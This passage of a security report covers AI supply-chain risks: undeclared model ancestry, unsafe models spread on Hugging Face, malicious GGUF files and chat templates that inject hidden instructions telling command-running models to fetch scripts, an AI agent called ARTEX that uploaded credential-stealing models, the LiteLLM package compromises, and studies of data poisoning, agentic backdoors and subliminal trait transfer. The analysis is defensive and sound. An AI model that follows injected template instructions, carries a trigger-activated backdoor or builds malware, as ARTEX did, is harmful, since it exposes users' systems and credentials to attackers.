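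Distillation makes a model's origins even harder to trace. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the "teacher". The student does not have to contain any of the teacher's weights or be the same size, but it can still pick up the teacher's traits, sometimes from training examples that do not visibly contain them.

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a merged model inherits from every model that went into it, and a distilled model inherits from both its teacher and the dataset. Anyone looking for the source of a fault has to follow all of these branches. Finding everything made with a faulty component can be impossible. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion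 and other image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

On Hugging Face, uploaders can declare a model's parent with a tag on the model's page. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of the registry by Jiang and colleagues, which found that information about models' origins was widely incomplete and rarely digitally signed.

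### How far unsafe models had spread

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) measured where models turn up after being flagged as unsafe. The study started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanning service from the security company Protect AI had flagged by January. Many of the flags concern the file rather than what the model has learned. For example, some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program opens the file.

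The three researchers then looked for these models in four places.

| Where they looked | How they searched | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public code on GitHub | The model's exact name | 3,757 of the models, in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | Packages published by projects that name a flagged model | 185 packages, from projects naming 68 of the models |
| Other models on Hugging Face | Tags that declare a parent | 419 descendants of 136 of the models |
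| Public web applications on Hugging Face | References in the application's code | 1,239 applications, naming 657 of the models |

More than a fifth of the flagged models were named in somebody's code, but a program that names a model may never load it. The name that appeared most often belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated testing, which few people would consider worrying.

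The most common of the others is a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text. It had over 655,000 downloads and 24 declared descendants, and its name appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications. Only four of the descendants had moved to SafeTensors, a format that stores the weights without commands, and the scanner had not checked most of the 24. A developer can remove this flaw by converting the file. The scanner does not check for poisoned training data, whose effects could persist in a descendant in any file format.

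The count of 419 descendants is probably much too low, because the researchers could only follow the tags. Of the flagged models, 3,765 declared a parent and 13,212 did not. Few organisations train large models from scratch, so many of those 13,212 presumably have an undeclared parent. But some may be small models that their makers did train from scratch, and the researchers could not tell which. They also searched only for exact names, so they would have missed renamed copies.

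Nguyen and colleagues also examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where the model came from or whether the file matched a known original. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw. In all but one, the program lacked the relevant protection or had switched it off. The researchers counted a missing setting as unsafe, but recent versions of PyTorch, one of the main AI libraries, apply the protection by default, so the real exposure is probably somewhat lower.

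### Identifying a model's ancestor without being told

If suppliers don't declare a model's parent, a buyer can try to work it out. With both sets of weights, the simplest method is to compare them number by number. One common measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of weights are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A single block of weights in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. Two blocks of random numbers of that size, centred on zero, would typically have a similarity within about 0.0002 of zero. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the similarity between a fine-tuned block and the original stays close to 1. Real weights are not purely random, so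 a careful tester would first measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated, but the gap between related and unrelated models is normally wide enough to leave little doubt. Ordinary compression mostly rounds the numbers, so it doesn't hide the resemblance either.

The units inside a layer of a neural network have no fixed order, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle them and rearrange their connections to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but a number-by-number comparison with the original would find almost no similarity. A tester can try to undo a plain shuffle by matching up the units before comparing them, but further training and other changes to the weights make this harder.

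Comparing weights is generally useless for a distilled model, because it may have started from different initial weights, and impossible for a model that the buyer rents online, because the buyer doesn't have the weights. In either case, the tester has to give both models the same prompts and see whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. This is weaker evidence, because two models may agree if their developers used much of the same text or if one model's writing got into the other's training data. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers a great deal while barely altering its weights.

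Both methods need a suspected ancestor to compare against. If a test wrongly reports a match for 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing one model with 300 well-known base models would produce about three false matches, and comparing it with all of the more than two million models on Hugging Face would produce about 20,000. A tester can reduce false matches by requiring a closer match. This works well for weights, but it would make a test on outputs miss more real descendants. If the true ancestor is a model that nobody outside the company has seen, neither method can identify it.

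A match does not show which model came first, either. Two models may be similar because both descend from a third.

These methods are good for catching false declarations, because a supplier that claims to have trained its model from scratch will have trouble explaining weights that nearly match someone else's. They are much less useful as a replacement for declarations, since they can miss an ancestor, and even a certain match doesn't show what data the supplier added. It would still be worth comparing weights across the 13,212 flagged models with no declared parent to better estimate how often descent goes unrecorded.

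### The packages underneath

The software around the model is better documented. To find out how much there is, Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs involved in building and running an AI system, such as scheduling training or storing models. They used a language model to list candidate open-source projects for each job, then kept those whose use in real systems they could confirm from a first-hand source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog. This left the 48 projects that lead to 11,508 packages.

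The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add another 309 million. General-purpose software, for tasks such as packaging programs and monitoring servers, makes up 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines and accounts for most of the indirect dependencies. A fault in this software can therefore affect data collection, training and the finished product. For example, attackers tampered with LiteLLM through a component of its build process.

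The 11,508 total measures how much code the 48 projects bring in, and no company necessarily uses all of them. It does not measure how many competing products would fail together if one package were faulty. Measuring that would require comparing the package lists of many finished products.

Package managers, the tools that download and install packages, automatically work out the dependencies of an AI system's ordinary software, and a developer can print the list in a few seconds. The list doesn't cover everything. For example, it can miss graphics drivers that a program loads only when it runs. The owner of a PLC usually has nothing comparable for its firmware. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers can also get automatic warnings when one of their packages has a known flaw, but the researchers found no equivalent for models. In this respect, the ordinary software in AI systems is ahead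 of industrial controllers, while the models lag behind that software.

### When sharing a component is worth the risk

If twenty competing products each have their own runtime, and each runtime has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, the expected number of flawed products is one (20 × 0.05). The expected number is also one if all twenty share one runtime with the same 5% chance, but the risk is very different because a flaw would then affect all twenty at once. The last column of the table shows the case where the twenty manufacturers pool their money for a better review of the shared runtime, which cuts the chance of a flaw to 1%.

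| | Twenty separate runtimes | One shared runtime | One shared runtime, better reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of flawed products | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one product is flawed | 64% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that two chosen products are both flawed | 0.25% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that all twenty are flawed | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% | 1% |

The figures in the first column are correct only if the flaws are independent. Manufacturers copy each other's designs and make the same mistakes, so the chance of twenty failures at once would be higher than 1 in 10²⁶, though still far below 5%.

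An operator that buys only one of the products faces a 5% risk whether or not its manufacturer shares a runtime. Sharing matters more to a government worried about hundreds of plants failing on the same day, or to an operator that buys two brands so that one can take over from the other. The chance that both brands are flawed is 1 in 400 with separate runtimes and 1 in 20 with a shared one. Even with the better-reviewed shared runtime, the chance is 1 in 100, four times as high as with separate runtimes.

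Still, there is a good case for sharing. The shared runtime has a 95% chance of leaving all twenty products sound, and a small manufacturer would probably write a worse one by itself. Manufacturers that share software can also benefit from repairs to faults that others find. In 2026, CODESYS credited ABB, which builds controllers on its runtime, with reporting a serious flaw involving user accounts, and ABB also reported one in the CODESYS software for the Modbus protocol. But more than 500 manufacturers were already building on CODESYS when Limes Security found about 40 flaws in its runtime and related programs. Having many customers does not guarantee a thorough review, perhaps because each assumes that another has done it.

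After the runtime is repaired, each manufacturer must also release new firmware that includes the repair. Suppose that each of the twenty manufacturers independently has a 90% chance of doing so within three months. On average eighteen would manage it, but the chance that all twenty would is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Owners of the remaining products would still be running firmware with a publicly known flaw.

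Shared software in AI systems is often easier to repair than a PLC's runtime. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs written with several AI libraries called the same few functions to download a model. A warning added to those functions could reach users of all the libraries through an ordinary update.

A base model is harder to repair. If its developer releases a corrected version, the models that others have already made from the old one don't change. Their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning, merging or compression with the new weights and test the result again, and a maker who doesn't know which base model was used won't know to do this. Further training can remove a base model's faults, so the 5% in the table is closer to an upper limit for models than for runtimes. But the problem with buying two brands remains. The software firm might add a second company's model to check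 every refund that the shop's assistant proposes. If both models come from the same base, the second may well approve refunds that the first should not have proposed.

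## Malicious code delivered with models and software packages

The flaws in ProConOS and CODESYS were programmers' mistakes. An attacker can also put malware into a component, so that customers who get the component from its official source install the malware too. This happened to industrial plants in 2014 and twice in 2026 to users of LiteLLM, a gateway library like the one in the shop's assistant.

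### Havex

In 2014, attackers known as Dragonfly broke into the support websites of three companies that sold remote-access and imaging products to industry. They replaced the installers there with versions that also contained the Havex malware. In Plant Engineering's *Securing the supply chain with cybersecurity*, the control-system specialist Eric Byres describes the suppliers as a route to the real targets, probably one or more large European drug companies. Once a plant had installed an infected remote-access program, the attackers could reach whatever that program could reach, including controllers behind the firewall.

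The customers had gone to the right website and downloaded the right product. Joel Langill, another specialist in the article, blames the suppliers, many of whom did not sign their software properly even though customers gave them "default trust" and had to download it to repair faults. Langill suggested that a supplier unable to sign its software could at least calculate a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to customers by phone or email. Sending the hash separately prevents an attacker who controls the website from replacing it along with the file.

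This check would have exposed the Havex installers, because the attackers put them on the website in place of the real ones, which the suppliers had already finished. It does not help if the attacker changes the program before the supplier calculates the hash.

### How a model download can run code

A model's weights are numbers, but a model usually comes with other files, and some weight formats can hold more than numbers.

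The oldest problem is pickle, a Python file format that accounts for many of the flags in Nguyen and colleagues' study. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object in memory. A step can call a function, so a malicious file can run a command on the computer that loads it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked steps that aren't needed to rebuild a model's weights.

A model with an unusual design may also need loading code that the standard libraries lack. Its developer can put Python files in the repository and name them in the model's configuration file. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such files only if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then runs before the library reads any weights, with the same access to files and passwords as the user's own programs.

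Chat templates are a less well-known way to deliver malicious code. A chat template is a small program that arranges the conversation into the text format the model was trained on, for instance by marking which words came from the user. An attacker can write a template that tries to break out of the template language and run commands directly. The transformers library prevents this by running templates in a restricted environment (a sandbox), but some model servers run them without one.

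A template can also do harm from inside a sandbox, even if the model's weights are sound, because its normal function is to add text to the conversation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that add instructions the user never sees. In one family of models, a certain phrase in the user's message makes the template insert a fake system instruction, which tells a model that can run commands to download and run a script.

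Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. The beginning of the file specifies where the weights end, and programs that load the file ignore anything after that point. An attacker can therefore append a complete malware program. The malware does not run by itself, but once the file is on the user's disk, a single command can extract and start it.

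SafeTensors, the safer format mentioned earlier, removes two of these dangers. It stores weights without commands, and its loader rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly, which leaves no room for an appended program. But the loading code and the template are in separate files, so a repository with SafeTensors weights can still contain malicious versions of either. The format also does not remove harmful behaviour that the model has learned. And it presumably cannot stop EvilModel, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021, which hides malware in the least significant digits of the weights. That malware is also inert until another program extracts it.

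### Five malicious models or seventeen thousand

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads and all five were still online. The word "victims" in the title of Düzgün's post is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people (as the post notes), and downloading one of these files was not enough to infect a computer.

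Two of the five belonged to a campaign called Mir2k. Its author uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end of each file. On the day of the scan, the author rewrote both templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. Someone who had inspected only the templates a week earlier would probably have approved both models.

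The first file had about half a megabyte of filler after the malware, enough to evade a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the second, compressing the malware removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. Comparing a file's length with the length its header implies is a simpler check and detects both.

The security company JFrog found a different attack in the same week. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account uploaded what looked like a version of a small Llama model on 24 November. The files contained a program that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers download models from Hugging Face might not notice this traffic.

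The uploader was an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4 under the direction of someone JFrog could not identify. It had put the same malicious code in custom loading files and in two pickle files, and had also tried to break out through the chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which leaked its own API key and database password. Five hours later the account published a second model, which had loading code but no weights and no pickle file for a scanner to flag. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

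Düzgün's five models are far fewer than the 16,977 that Protect AI's scanner had flagged as unsafe by January, but the two figures measure different things. The five are models that someone deliberately built to attack users. A scanner can flag a model because its file can run commands or calls a function that attackers often use, whatever the author intended. Protect AI's scanner flagged even Hugging Face's own test model. Düzgün's count also covers a single day, so it leaves out JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days before.

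False alarms can account for a large gap too, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose that 100 of the 3.27 million repositories are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.005 \times (3{,}273{,}389 - 100) \approx 16{,}400$$

Only about one warning in 173 would then be correct. These rates are invented and are not an estimate for Protect AI's scanner, but they show how a scanner that is right about 99.5% of harmless models can still produce more warnings than anyone has time to check. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 327 false alarms, which a small team could examine by hand. But a scanner that raises so few false alarms might also miss more of the 100 malicious models.

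Some reports include things that are not really models. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used Hugging Face only to store the malware and the stolen data, so no one had to load a model to be infected. Download figures can also mislead. Claw Times, a news site, reports that a fake OpenAI repository with malware showed 244,000 downloads, but the security company HiddenLayer thought the number might be inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that liked it were automatically generated.

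### The first LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, so a server that runs it may hold keys for many model providers. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests the code and publishes new versions. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March 2026 attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to point to malicious code. A pipeline that requested the same version as the day before could therefore receive different code. PyPI (2026), the main registry for Python packages, attributes the LiteLLM attack to a token that leaked through the compromised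 component.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so even a careful review of that code would not have found the malware. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

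This last feature exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A developer named McMahon traced the freeze on his machine to the package, and the company FutureSearch reported it to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Without the attackers' programming error, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

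LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined the package, but it advises anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC to check whether they received an infected version. Some of them had LiteLLM only because another package installed it. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because LiteLLM had specified the exact version of each dependency in it.

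The damage took months to estimate. In August, the security company CloudSEK published a reconstruction based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. It covers more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, according to paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from that many organisations.

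In response, LiteLLM's developers replaced the maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code on GitHub. They rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments and began signing their Docker images. They also commissioned an outside audit and started paying researchers who reported flaws. LiteLLM said that signatures would let users detect malicious releases published with stolen registry passwords, which is roughly how the March attack worked.

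### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM said that on 21 October its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The table follows the account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The table's last column is an outside judgement about what could have interrupted each step.

| When | What happened | What could have stopped it |
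| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 May | An employee published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. | Cancelling the key |
| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. | A token limited to the repositories the tool needed |
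| After 10 October | The attacker added automated jobs to internal repositories to extract more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. | Keeping secrets away from jobs that nobody has reviewed |
| Before the release | The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The change did not get approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. | An alert whenever someone switches off a restriction |
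| 21 October | One stolen engineer's identity started the release and the other approved it. | Approval from a device that the attacker could not reach |

LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve every release. Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, because it wanted to release fixes more often. Jensen and Wang argue that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, and probably used two engineers' identities to attract less attention. They may be right, but removing the rule would have left another suspicious entry in the logs.

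The infected version appeared at about 11:40 UTC, early morning in California. The team noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the copies on PyPI frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images during this time. The official Docker image had been the safe choice in March, but in October the attacker controlled the process that produced it.

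Comparing the package with its public source could have revealed the malware. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files that appeared in no public commit, and a release label pointing to code marked as version 1.108.0. LiteLLM had made much the same comparison for its older releases after the March attack. Singh also found four small, harmless edits of a kind present in earlier clean releases. A tool that required an exact match would have flagged these too, which makes the comparison harder to automate.

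Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

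LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and began cancelling all its tokens. In November it stopped signing releases with a stored key, which an attacker can steal, and tied each signature to the automated process that makes the release. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows the command that users now run to check this. The command specifies a process in the `project-releaser` repository, apparently the same release system that the attacker redirected in October. An attacker who regained that much control could probably produce a release that passes the check.

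### Scanning and waiting

Scanners are good at finding commands in pickle files, copies of known malware, and files whose length doesn't match their header. They are much worse at catching a malicious template that adds a plausible sentence to the conversation, because harmless templates add text too. A scan result applies only to the version scanned, and the Mir2k models changed after they were uploaded. An operator can deal with such changes by downloading one exact version, scanning it, and keeping that copy.

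The scanner needs protection as well. Trivy ran inside a pipeline that held publishing credentials, so whoever took over Trivy could steal them. A scanner could do the same work with much less risk in a separate environment that has no credentials and no route to the release system.

Registries can remove malware quickly once someone reports it, but they are also targets. In July 2026, attackers used an autonomous AI agent to break into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company saw no evidence that the attackers had altered public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If they had, users would have been downloading malware from the official site, as the Havex victims did.

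Waiting before installing new versions is a strong defence. A company that waited until a version had been public for two days would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, which lasted less than two hours on PyPI. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned a waiting period for the packages it uses. Waiting depends on someone else finding the malware first. Security companies can find malware even if every user waits, because they examine new packages without installing them on working systems. However, the March attack was exposed when an ordinary user's computer froze.

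The delay is more dangerous when the new version fixes a serious flaw. LiteLLM warns that attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a published fix how to exploit the old version. It plans to give some organisations the most urgent fixes privately before publishing them. On publication day, everyone else would have to choose between a version with a known flaw and one that few people have examined. Plants face the same choice over a longer period. A plant that updates its controllers once a year would very probably have avoided both of LiteLLM's infected releases, but it could run for months with a flaw like the ones in CODESYS.

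## Poisoned data and hidden behaviour in model weights

A model can be dangerous even if its files contain no malware, because someone may have trained it to misbehave. For example, a tampered dataset could train a shop's AI assistant to pay refunds to anyone who mentions a certain brand of kettle. A malware scanner would correctly pass both the dataset and the weights.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who controls training or can edit the weights can create a backdoor without poisoning any data.

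### What counts as a backdoor

Let *f* be the clean model and *f̃* the altered one. For an ordinary input *x* and a trigger *t*, an ideal backdoor satisfies two conditions:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde f(x \oplus t) = r^{*}$$

Here *x* ⊕ *t* is the input *x* with the trigger *t* added, and *r*\* is the output the attacker wants. For the shop, *x* might be a complaint about a late delivery, *t* the brand of kettle and *r*\* a request to the refund plugin.

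Real backdoors only come close to this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes them by how often they fail to fire on triggered inputs and how often they fire on ordinary ones. An attacker cares a lot about the second error rate, because an assistant that issued refunds at random would soon attract attention. The trigger can be any condition a model can learn to recognise, such as a date or a writing style.

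### How poisoned data gets into a training set

An early method exploited the way developers share image datasets. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains have since expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, would cost about $60. If the list included a hash of each image, the downloader could reject the replacements, much as Langill proposed for industrial software. But a hash can't help if the content was already poisoned when someone compiled the list.

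Comment sections give attackers a more general way to poison training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on a random web page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own and ran the pages through an openly published filtering process.

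| Step | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment is more likely to pass if it is on a good article. No advertisements got through, because Common Crawl's saved copy of the page leaves out their content.

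An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post roughly 6,300 comments. The true number is probably higher, since the simulation left out moderators and spam filters, and other developers filter their data differently.

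Poisoning a purchased dataset takes fewer steps, because the data company's employees and contractors can write to it directly and the buyer may not filter it at all.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. The research came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Most earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

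The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

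Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered an increase of 50 a clear sign of gibberish.

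With 250 documents the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smaller model, but this did not protect it.

The result held for fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples to do this with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The software firm therefore could not rely on buying more data to dilute the kettle conversations.

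The experiment has two important limits. First, a backdoor that makes a model pay refunds or steal data may be much harder to teach than one that makes it produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance. Second, the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language to German, slowly weakened when they continued training a poisoned model on clean text.

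Combining the 250 documents directly with the comment figures would also be a mistake, because the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison survived.

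### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through all of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which the attacker could replace at any time without changing the model again.

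The poison consisted mostly of plausible technical writing. In one document, a programmer described a routine repair and mentioned that files in a certain folder require the attacker's installation command. These documents worked far better than example conversations in which an assistant gave the command. With one of the triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts when poisoned with the technical documents and on 3.2% when poisoned with the conversations.

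That trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. The other was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of prompts on which, after all stages of training, at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
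| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In single attempts, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. Results also varied a lot between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model with the file path.

The poison totalled 100 million tokens, far more than in the 2025 experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the command never appeared. Their documents were only about 200 tokens long, so this doesn't quite count as a failed replication. Their runs on 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison, because those contained slightly more poisoned text than the original 250. In those runs, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, which was tested in a single run, and on 0.1%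 or fewer in the smaller ones. So 250 documents are enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that they are enough to make an agent run an attacker's command.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models, but Graf and colleagues saw nearly the opposite with a different kind of poison, comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap was under three percentage points, and the smallest models kept more of the effect than the largest. A preference between two companies may be easier to overwrite than a rule about a file path, because clean training examples hardly ever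 mention the path.

An attack is easier if the attacker has access to the fine-tuning data. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger was the year. The poisoned training conversations were copies of clean ones with a 2026 date and one extra action, which sent login details to the attacker. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when they outnumbered the clean ones, the model sent login details even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

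### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that a buyer can read every line of a dataset and still miss poisoned examples.

In those experiments, a "teacher" model told to love owls, for example, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. The preference transferred when the two models shared a base model but not between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

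The usual explanation for the shared-ancestry condition is that when the student's weights are nearly the same as the teacher's, adjusting them to reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. Much of the effect seems to come from a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that the transfer mostly disappears if training ignores the rare tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree.

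Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from a teacher model to a student model through number sequences as well. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on number sequences without names or French, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Its training used the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which a data buyer would not have. The researchers also report a successful transfer from number sequences alone, but it took 4.5 million of them.

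Other researchers doubt that subliminal learning is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the fine-tuning adapter and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. A Qwen student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

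In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree about the role of adapters, because they produced subliminal learning while fine-tuning all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found that the teacher and student do not have to share a base model, although the effect is much stronger when they do. With the same base model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

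A different base model is therefore decent protection when the data is number sequences, but it may not be when the data is ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data or was trained on it. The attack could plant behaviour triggered by a password, and it worked despite eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. If the data company had used a model to write its support conversations, the software firm would have to trust that model as well as the company's staff.

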